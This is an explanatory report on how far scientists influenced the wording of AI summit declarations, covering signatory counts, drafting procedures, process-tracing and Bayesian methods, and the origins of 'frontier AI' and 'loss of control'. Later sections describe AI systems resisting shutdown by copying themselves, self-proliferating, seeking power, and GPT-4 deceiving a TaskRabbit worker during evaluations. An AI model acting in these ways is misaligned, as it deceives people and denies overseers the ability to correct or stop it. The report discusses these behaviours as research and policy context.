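# Scientists' influence on the wording of AI summit declarations

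## The AI summits, their declarations and the three terms in question

An AI summit is an international meeting at which heads of government and ministers discuss the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence, usually with company executives, researchers and civil society groups present. Britain hosted the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Every summit has produced at least one summit text, meaning a declaration, statement or set of commitments that participants endorsed. None of these texts is legally binding.

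The series has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from a research group at Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it an "improvised sequence of summits" and urged governments to give it a firmer structure. Eighteen months later, in an update with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. The next hosts are Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

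| Summit | Host | Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent annexed | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul | as above | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU |
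| Seoul | as above | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | AI companies |
| Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 21 February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at adoption; later counts reach 91 |

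### Who signed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries plus the European Union, which is why the number of signatories appears as both 28 and 29. At Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed separate texts on successive days (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers' text is longer and deals far more with risk. China signed at Bletchley, is missing from both Seoul lists, and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. The United States and the United Kingdom signed all of these texts except the Paris statement.

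Counts of the Paris signatories vary considerably, mainly because the Élysée, the office of the French president, published two different lists. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued on 11 February 2025, has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, as numbers 15 and 16, so only 57 countries are listed. The other 15 entries include the UN and the OECD, but also the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po. A French version with the same date, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has 60 names. It lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. This looks like the corrected list, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same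 60 names in English.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported 58 countries on the day, but the faulty list numbers its last country 58, so the paper may have reached that figure by accident. Other figures are harder to explain. AL24 News, in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), attributed a count of 61 countries to the Élysée. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, gave 61 "countries and regional blocs", and Climate Action, in *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, gave 63 signatories, of which 61 were countries. HCAMag, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, gave both 60 and 64. A few governments may have signed late, since on 11 February a spokesperson for the British prime minister was still telling Reuters that discussions were ongoing. But neither Élysée list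 has 61 countries. The best-supported count is 58 countries and two regional bodies, 60 signatories in all.

The reported number of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration also changed, though here it is more likely because governments kept joining. India's public broadcaster, News On AIR, reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's IT minister split that into 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 26 February, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91 countries and organisations.

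### How governments write a summit text

The host government writes the first draft, sends it to the other governments for comment, and circulates revised versions until enough of them accept the wording. Most of this happens in private. Outsiders learn about it largely from leaked drafts and from bodies such as the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments must agree before the Union can endorse a declaration.

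The Council's papers show that the wording of the Paris statement was settled days before the summit opened on Monday 10 February 2025. The member states began a written procedure, a vote by correspondence, on 5 February, extended it twice, and finished at 19:09 on 6 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted in favour of the European Commission endorsing the statement on the Union's behalf. Its subject line includes the abbreviation "NBI", for non-binding instrument. Italy stated for the record that it might or might not join one of the initiatives in the statement, an AI platform on which it had too few details. Such reservations are common at this stage because they are easier than reopening the text.

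On 7 February the Council's secretariat sent delegations the statement to be adopted, with "XX" in place of the number of countries. That version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is nearly word for word what the Élysée published four days later, but one sentence differs. In the earlier version the participants were working towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", and in the published one they only take note of discussions in other international forums. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the Indian and French officials Singh and Verdier, describes a group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months before the summit to chart what AI governance covers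 and needs. The mapping was probably this group's work. If so, the draft's one sentence about that work was removed in the four days before publication.

India's timetable was similar. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the date on the draft's cover, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union circulated a revised text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which listed the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C" and used the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times. The final days may have been less orderly than in Paris. Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that most people expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday. Fortune gave no reason for the delay, which could have been over the wording or only the signatures.

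"Non-binding" means that no parliament ratifies the text, no court enforces it and no government faces a penalty for ignoring it. Drafters choose verbs to match. In the Bletchley declaration, the signatories "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and they qualify anything that sounds like a duty with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "based on national circumstances".

Under this procedure, a researcher has little time to get a particular term into a summit text. This is easiest before the host writes its first draft, when a few officials in one capital are deciding what the summit is about. After that, the researcher needs a government to propose the change and others to accept it. By the last week, many ministries have usually cleared the wording several times, and officials have strong reasons to leave it alone.

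### Why non-binding words matter

Even if nothing follows from breaking a declaration, its wording matters, partly because governments use agreed language as a starting point for the next text. The leaders at Seoul wrote that they were building on the Bletchley summit. The Paris signatories commended both earlier summits, though they dropped most of their vocabulary. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the Paris statement built on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. An official has an easier job proposing a phrase that other governments have already signed than proposing a new one. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, accepting wording it had no part in negotiating.

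Governments also cite the texts to justify spending money and setting up institutions. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a statement of 9 November 2023, ministers presented a new international report on the science of AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as building on the Bletchley Declaration's commitment to scientific collaboration. Velasco and colleagues wrote in the 2025 memo that the summit commitments gave other initiatives something to build on, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The memo argues for continuing the summits, so its claim calls for some caution, but it is plausible that a voluntary commitment could shape guidance under a binding law.

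Wording agreed at one summit can also be dropped at the next. The ministers at Seoul announced an ambition to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not contain the word "threshold".

Refusals to sign are perhaps the better evidence that governments take the wording seriously. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, although it was not binding and refusing brought them a day of bad headlines. CSIS reported that the United States objected to the statement's stress on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, while a British spokesperson complained that it was not clear enough on global governance and national security.

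### Frontier AI, loss of control and capability thresholds

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The signatories at Bletchley defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A chatbot model that writes software, summarises contracts and answers chemistry questions as well as any other model is frontier AI, but an email spam filter is not, however well it works. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being frontier AI when somebody builds a better one. The signatories also included some specialised systems with harmful capabilities, which would cover, for instance, a tool for designing dangerous biological molecules. Velasco and colleagues use "advanced AI" in almost the same sense, so a document can discuss frontier AI without using the phrase.

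*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might try to shut down an AI agent and find that it has copied itself to computers the company cannot reach. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but does not use the phrase "loss of control". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it. A week later, in the statement to Parliament, British ministers reported that those attending had found "loss of control" to be among the most pressing dangers. The Seoul ministers described the same concern in more detail, as a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

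A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model requires set safeguards. For example, a developer might decide in advance that if a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, nobody outside the company gets access until specified protections are in place. The ability to help make such a virus is a *dangerous capability*, and the threshold is the level of that ability at which the developer has to act. A *risk threshold* is a level of risk judged unacceptable unless somebody reduces it, such as a given yearly chance of a deadly outbreak. Capability is easier to test because evaluators can put questions to the model, whereas an estimate of risk also depends on who would misuse the model and what obstacles they would face. The Seoul ministers wrote of thresholds of risk and, separately, of capabilities that could pose severe risks.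 The origins of the two thresholds have to be traced separately, since a paper that proposes one may not propose the other.

### The question

Researchers were using these terms before any government signed a text that contained them or something like them. Researchers may therefore have put the terms there, but the order of events fits other explanations too. The host's officials may have picked up the vocabulary from AI companies that had their own reasons to like it. Governments may have wanted a summit on extreme risks anyway and borrowed terms already in use. Some phrases in the final texts may also be what remained after several delegations weakened a stronger draft, in which case no scientist wrote those phrases, even if one wrote the original wording.

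"Scientist" is a loose category too. The people who study these risks work in universities, AI companies and, increasingly, governments, and may move between them. The 2025 memo has 30 authors, including Bengio, several Oxford academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Representatives of the organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. The memo mainly recommended that the summits keep their focus on the governance of advanced AI. Weeks later, the Paris signatories published a statement that did not mention frontier AI. The memo may have come too late, since it appeared in January and the EU's member states voted on the text in the first week of February. It shows that researchers had access to the people who run the summits, but it is much harder to show that a phrase came out of such access and would have been missing without it.

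## How to tell whether scientists caused a phrase to appear

If scientists caused a phrase to appear in a summit text, the text would not have contained it without them. Nobody can rerun a summit without the scientists to check, and there have been too few summits for statistics to help. The alternative is to study one text closely and look for the traces that each possible cause would have left, a method political scientists call process tracing.

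The term "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers used it around 1970 for studying the intermediate steps in a person's reasoning. According to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2012), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for historical cases. George and Andrew Bennett later explained the idea with a row of fifty dominoes. Someone finds them all lying flat and wants to know whether the first one knocked down the rest, or whether the wind or a bump to the table did it. The first and last dominoes cannot settle this, but the positions of the others might, and so might a witness who heard them fall one after another. Bennett and Checkel add that several causes can act at once, since the table may be shaking while the dominoes are hitting each other.

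Beach and Pedersen's *Process-Tracing Methods* distinguishes three variants of process tracing: testing a theory, building a theory, and explaining a particular outcome. Explaining the wording of a summit text belongs to the third, so a general theory about experts and governments matters only as far as it helps explain that text.

### Access, uptake and survival

A researcher's phrase gets into a summit text only if three things happen. First, the researcher reaches the people who write or negotiate the text, through a meeting, an advisory post or a paper they read (*access*). Second, those people put the researcher's term or idea into a draft (*uptake*). Third, the term is still there, perhaps altered, when governments adopt the text (*survival*).

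Evidence of access is fairly easy to find, because guest lists, appointments and acknowledgements are often public. Evidence of uptake is much scarcer. Researchers need a dated draft, and preferably two, to show that a term was absent before the contact and present after it, so the Bletchley draft that leaked in October 2023 is a useful clue. Survival can be checked by comparing a draft with the published text, but it depends mostly on other governments, so it reveals little about where the term came from. A phrase may also survive because no delegation cared enough to object.

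Researchers can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The Oxford memo of January 2025 is a case of access with no visible uptake. The sentence about mapping AI governance that disappeared from the Paris statement is probably a case of uptake without survival. Researchers can also affect only the last step, by persuading a government to defend a phrase that its own officials wrote. If researchers talk officials out of a phrase, the final text will not show the researchers' influence.

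Altered wording, such as "issues of control" for "loss of control" at Bletchley, also makes influence harder to trace. An analyst has to decide in advance how close the wording must be, or any resemblance will count as a match.

### Rival explanations

Four other causes could put a researcher's term into a summit text without any researcher having caused it to be there.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the *host's agenda*. The host's officials may want a summit on extreme risks to attract investment, for example, or to find a diplomatic role that no other country has taken. If so, the subject, and perhaps the term, should appear in the host's speeches and planning papers from before the researchers gained access. If officials began using the term only after meeting the researchers, this explanation is weaker but still possible.

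*Other governments' agendas* would affect the wording later, between drafts. A phrase probably came from a particular delegation if it is missing from the host's first draft, appears after a round of comments and matches that delegation's own national documents.

Company lobbying is harder to separate from scientist input, because AI companies employ many of the people who write the papers. It seems sensible to count a paper by a company's researchers as scientist input, and a request by its policy staff to a ministry for wording that helps the company as lobbying, but the same person may do both. Companies could have a commercial reason to like a term such as "frontier AI", for instance if they would prefer rules for future models to rules for the products they already sell. The best evidence would come from cases where a company's interests and its researchers' views differ, since the final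 wording can then follow only one of them.

The last rival explanation is a *common vocabulary*. Researchers, journalists, companies and officials may all have been using a term already, so that nobody in particular passed it to the drafters. This is a third-variable problem. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) gives the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter drives both. Scientists may have coined the term, but that alone would not show that they got it into the declaration.

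These causes can work together. In a 2019 note attached to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another, and that treating them as if they did makes tests less useful. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), Fairfield and Charman treat each mixture of causes as a separate explanation. They list five for why presidents broke their promises to protect domestic industry, ranging from "predominantly" a wish to serve voters to "predominantly" a wish for personal gain, with an equal mix in the middle. They admit that the line between "predominantly" and "mostly" is hard to draw, and anyone who concludes that scientists "mostly" caused a phrase will have the same trouble.

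### The four tests

Van Evera classifies evidence by two properties of the prediction behind it. A prediction is *certain* if the explanation has to produce the evidence, so failing to find it counts against the explanation. It is *unique* if no other known explanation would produce the evidence. Combining the two properties gives four tests.

| Test | Prediction | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example for a phrase in a summit text |
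|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | neither certain nor unique | slight support | slight doubt | A researcher who uses the phrase met the host's officials |
| Hoop | certain, not unique | a little support | the explanation fails | Scientists were using the phrase, in print or in private, before the draft |
| Smoking-gun | unique, not certain | strong support | a little doubt | An email in which a researcher proposes the sentence that the drafter then used |
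| Doubly decisive | certain and unique | the explanation holds and its rivals fail | the explanation fails | A complete drafting file that names the source of every change |

The names come from criminal cases. If the accused was out of the state on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but being in town does not make him guilty, so his whereabouts are a hoop the accusation must pass through. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect without one may still be. Security footage of bank robbers' faces can both convict and clear suspects. Such evidence is rare, and Van Evera concedes that political scientists usually have straws in the wind.

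Identical wording in a paper and a government draft may seem to be conclusive evidence that the paper influenced the draft, but it is weaker evidence if the wording in both could plausibly have come from an earlier document. Historians have disagreed in a similar way about a warlike meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military leaders in December 1912. One school took the meeting as a sign that the German elite was plotting a major war, while critics replied that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean.

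How much missing evidence matters depends on certainty, meaning how likely the evidence would be to turn up if the claim were true. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 with Spain in order to seize the Philippines. Opponents point out that the leaders' diaries, letters and official files don't mention a conspiracy, and these historians reply that good conspirators leave no records. The dispute is over how likely a conspiracy would have been to leave a record. TASO, a British centre for research on access to higher education, repeats a simpler example in a briefing on the method. A person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because such a complete search would almost certainly have found a coin. A search for the origins of a summit text is far from complete, because governments keep most of their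 drafts and emails private. If no email from a researcher has come to light, that is only a straw in the wind. It would be close to a failed hoop test if a government had released its whole drafting file.

The strength of a clue also depends on what the analyst already knows. Collier shows this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer. A surgical knife found with the trainer is a smoking gun for his plan to injure the horse if such knives are extraordinarily rare, but only a straw in the wind if they are merely unusual. An unusual phrase in a draft is likewise a stronger clue the rarer it is, and an analyst can partly judge its rarity by checking how many other documents of the period contain it.

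In "Silver Blaze", Holmes solves the case largely by elimination. Hoop tests rule out both human suspects, an intruder and the trainer himself, and several weaker clues then point to the horse, which kicked its trainer to death. Elimination works here because the list of suspects is complete and only one of them struck the blow. We can't assume either condition holds for a summit text, because an unknown official may have come up with the phrase independently, and two of the suspects may have acted together.

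### Putting numbers on a clue

Fairfield is a political scientist and Charman a physicist. They regard the four categories as unnecessary, because evidence is always stronger or weaker by degrees. They recommend Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, in the form that compares two explanations:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

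$H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two explanations and $E$ is the clue. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more likely $H_1$ seemed than $H_2$ before the clue was found. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the clue if $H_1$ is true divided by the probability of finding it if $H_2$ is true. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

In an example with invented figures, an analyst thinks scientists are as likely as not to be the source of a passage, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Then a rare phrase from a research paper turns up in a leaked draft. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.6 if scientists were the source, allowing for officials' frequent paraphrasing, and at 0.15 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so the odds that scientists were the source become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

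Next the analyst discovers that the paper came out after the draft. Scientists could still be the source, because they may have shown officials an early manuscript or used the phrase in a meeting. But if a later publication date is one-tenth as likely when scientists were the source as when they were not, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the odds fall to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to 1. The probability is then 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%, which is lower than before the analyst found either clue. The phrase may instead have passed from the government to the paper.

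The weak point in this calculation is the 0.15 probability of the clue "if scientists were not the source". Fairfield and Charman argue that such a figure means little until the analyst has named the alternatives. In their example, suspect A's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but it proves very little if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

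The same is true of the invented phrase. Suppose the four rival explanations were equally likely to begin with, and the probability of finding the phrase was 0.05 under a common vocabulary, 0.05 under other governments' agendas, 0.1 under the host's agenda and 0.4 under company lobbying, since a lobbyist may well quote the same paper. The average is 0.15, as before. The phrase then favours scientists by 12 to 1 over a common vocabulary, but only by 1.5 to 1 over lobbying. The overall ratio of 4 to 1 hides how little the phrase helps to distinguish scientists' influence from lobbying, the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart.

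Even without that complication, a ratio of 4 is modest. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels. Bennett had illustrated a smoking-gun test with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which give that ratio, and Fairfield and Charman replied that it was too weak to count as one. They suggest 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. A matching phrase in a summit draft is unlikely to come close to that by itself.

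They also give advice on testimony, which is most of the evidence the public has about summits. They treat the evidence as the fact that a certain person said a certain thing, whether or not it was true. A minister would probably announce that leading scientists shaped a declaration if they had, and might well do so if they hadn't, because the claim lends the text authority. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. An official who admitted that a company had supplied a sentence would be more convincing, because the admission is embarrassing. Beach and Pedersen judge the accuracy of a source separately from the explanations under test. Fairfield and Charman object that this cannot work in general, since the same person may have a reason to lie under one explanation and none under another. Their objection seems right for summits, where almost everyone who knows what happened also took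 part.

Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that no clear procedure exists for turning interviews and archives into probabilities, and that precise figures may only disguise the vagueness. Their worked analysis of a single Chilean tax reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book of theirs, Bennett (2022) reports a colleague's defence that the approach makes visible the judgments researchers had to make anyway. That is probably its main use for summit texts. A sceptic who rejects the figure of 29% has to say which probability is wrong, and the two sides can then argue about something specific, such as how often officials would come up with that phrase by themselves.

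### Clues that depend on one another

Multiplying ratios is legitimate only if the analyst works out each new one with the earlier clues already taken into account. For two clues, the rule is

$$P(E_1 E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)$$

The last term is the probability of the second clue given both the explanation and the first clue. Leaving out the first clue can greatly inflate the result.

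Suppose, again with invented figures, that three newspapers report that a researcher wrote a passage, and that each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, multiplying the three ratios gives 64 to 1, or 98%. But if the second and third newspapers simply repeated the first, they would have done so whether or not the story was true. Their ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Even weak clues add up if they are independent. Three with a ratio of 2 give 8 to 1, or 89%.

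Many clues about the origin of a summit phrase depend on one another. A phrase that appears in both the last draft and the published declaration counts as one piece of evidence, because officials carried it over. The same applies to a term that governments reuse from one summit to the next. Several participants' memories may also come from one briefing. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman treated statements by the former president and a finance ministry official as a single piece of evidence, reasoning that the two had surely discussed the matter.

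A source that an analyst finds first may also depend on one found later. In one hypothetical case, an informant tells a story in December 2005, and the analyst then finds the same story in a newspaper article from May 2005. The informant cannot have influenced an article published seven months earlier, but may have read it. Similarly, a researcher interviewed today about Bletchley has had years to read the press coverage.

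### Other ways to measure influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have quicker methods than process tracing, and Andreas Dür compared it with two of them in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008). One is attributed influence, in which the analyst asks lobbyists, officials or observers who had an effect. This takes little work and can pick up conversations that left no documents. But it measures reputation as much as influence, and people have reasons to exaggerate or hide their own part.

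Another method is preference attainment, in which the analyst compares what each group wanted with what it got. The closer the outcome is to a group's wishes, the more influence the analyst presumes it had. The method can cover hundreds of cases, and it works even if the lobbying was secret. Its weakness is that a group may get what it wants by luck. Researchers who wanted a summit on extreme risks were satisfied with Bletchley, but so was the British government that called it, and preference attainment alone cannot separate their influence. Dür recommended using several methods together.

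Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell's framework comes closer to the problem of scientists at summits because it deals with non-governmental organisations in environmental negotiations, where the organisations may talk to delegates but have no vote. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001) defines influence as deliberately passing information to negotiators who then behave differently from how they otherwise would have. It asks what the organisations did, whether delegates' positions and the agreed text reflected it, and what would probably have happened without them. A later book, *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), grades influence as low if the organisations take part without effect, moderate if they shape the negotiations but not the outcome, and high if they shape both. These grades roughly match access, uptake and survival, but the definition requires intent. If an official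 copied a term from a paper by a scientist who never approached a government, Betsill and Corell would not count it as influence, although the scientist still caused the wording.

Text-reuse software finds passages that two documents share, even if the wording differs slightly. John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used it in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015) to find earlier bills whose language ended up in the American health care law of 2010. The software works well on bills because they are long and lawyers copy them in blocks. A summit declaration has only a few pages, and the terms in question have two or three words, too few to prove copying. The software would also miss a paraphrase. It is more useful for comparing successive drafts of one declaration, where it can quickly show which sentence changed, but not who changed it or why.

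### Epistemic communities

None of these methods explains why governments would take their words from scientists. Peter Haas gives the best-known answer in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

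Haas argues that when an issue is new and technical, leaders may not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to experts. The experts describe the problem, narrow the options and sometimes take posts in ministries and international bodies. If the experts form a network across several countries, their governments may reach the same view without any of them forcing the others. In his work on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that the governments that had let marine scientists and ecologists into their administrations became the strongest supporters of the joint clean-up plan.

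Advanced AI in 2023 was new and technical enough to fit Haas's account of epistemic communities, but it is less clear whether the researchers fit it. AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community in his sense, because they disagree sharply over whether loss of control is a serious prospect. A smaller group who agree about the danger and about what governments should do would fit much better, but a government that listens to them has already chosen one side of a scientific dispute.

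The main objection is that officials pick experts who already agree with them. A minister who worries about extreme risks appoints researchers who share that worry, and their terms then appear in the declaration. There will be evidence that the scientists had access and that officials adopted their terms, even though the minister's views came first. The host's agenda would then be the real cause of the wording, and the scientists would have supplied the justification.

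Scientists may have persuaded officials, or officials may have selected scientists who already agreed with them. Persuasion is more likely if officials changed their position after taking advice, particularly if the advice was unwelcome. It also helps to know whether officials consulted researchers who disagreed, and whether the experts' careers in government began before or after the policy did. Even experts selected for their views may have influenced a declaration's wording. An official who has already decided to hold a summit on extreme risks still needs words for those risks, and will probably take them from the experts already advising the government.

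## Where the terms came from: research papers up to July 2023

Scientists could have supplied the wording of the Bletchley or Seoul texts only if they were using the terms before officials drafted those texts. They were, though they had used some terms for much longer than others. Scientists had published concerns about losing control of machines since at least 1960, whereas "frontier AI" took on its present meaning only in the spring and summer of 2023. Detailed proposals to tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities also date from those months.

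### Frontier AI

"Frontier" has meant "cutting-edge" for decades. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, a University of Nottingham blog post, traced the term through dictionaries and databases. The Oxford English Dictionary has an example of "frontier technology" from 1955, about guided missiles. In a database of news articles, she found "frontier AI" from 2018 onwards, quite often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister wanted experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". Academic papers began to use the phrase in 2019, and again the first authors were Chinese. In these uses, "frontier" describes research, with no suggestion of danger, and may translate an ordinary Chinese word for "cutting-edge". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) also dates the phrase to 2018, but as a name for the powerful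 models behind chatbots. None of Nerlich's examples from that year has this meaning.

The narrower meaning appeared in May 2023 in a paper about testing, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). It "loosely" defined the frontier as models that are close to or above the average capability of the best existing ones and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper argues that a model may have a harmful ability that nobody intended or noticed, because developers train general-purpose models on a great deal of data without choosing every ability they will acquire. Some abilities come to light only later. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better.

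Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it was inclined to. They defined extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception and help with weapons. Another was "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes from its developer's computers, earns money and rents hardware to run copies of itself. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the tests, GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

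Six weeks later, on 6 July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made danger part of the definition of frontier AI. It used the term for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were close to those in the May paper and included letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and "evading human control" through deception.

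The July paper argued for regulation. Most existing and proposed rules covered particular uses of AI, such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules would miss some of the worst risks, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning in a widely available model with many uses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals. Models also spread fast. Meta meant its LLaMA model only for approved researchers, but within a week of the announcement users had posted it on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments had to start regulating models while companies were still developing them. They proposed safety standards, duties to report to a regulator, and possibly licences.

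The May and July definitions cover different models. For example, a model released in 2030 that was well behind the best of its day, but good enough to guide a novice through making a virus, would be frontier AI under the July definition but not the May one. Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that the models already on sale in 2023 did not appear to have capabilities this dangerous, so strictly their term described models that might come next. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a law.

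The third definition came from companies. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic (2023) listed the forum's aims as safety research, best practice, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and applying AI to society's biggest problems. The White House had also used the word "frontier" that month, in a document on voluntary commitments by AI companies.

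| Text | Date | What makes a model "frontier" | Is danger part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and different from other models | no |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 6 July 2023 | highly capable, and could have dangerous capabilities | yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July 2023 | large-scale, and exceeds the most advanced existing models | no |
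| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | only for specialised systems |

The Bletchley definition is closest to the companies'. The Forum wrote of models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and the declaration's wording is nearly the same, with "match or exceed" in place of "exceed". The declaration also covers some specialised systems, which Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out. They thought other laws should deal with somebody who builds a tool for designing poisons, since the intention is much easier to prove. The Bletchley definition therefore probably didn't come straight from the July paper. Its similarity to the Forum's text is only slight evidence that companies had more influence than researchers, because there are few ways to define something as the best of its kind.

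### Loss of control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and be unable to interfere with it in time. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* centred on what he called the control problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, subtitled his 2019 book "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control".

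Technical papers turned this worry into problems that researchers could work on. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three Berkeley colleagues modelled a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once somebody turns it off. But if the robot is unsure what its owner wants, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the owner's decision to use it is evidence that the robot was about to do something wrong.

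*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by a group of university researchers, generalised the point. Suppose an AI system can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of nine others. If its goal is random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the best choice nine times in ten. The proof concerns perfect planners with random goals, and real models do not fit that description. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to narrow this gap by studying trained agents, though still under simplifying assumptions. Richard Ngo of OpenAI, with two university co-authors, argued in 2022 that the methods companies were using to train chatbots could teach a model to deceive people and pursue its own goals.

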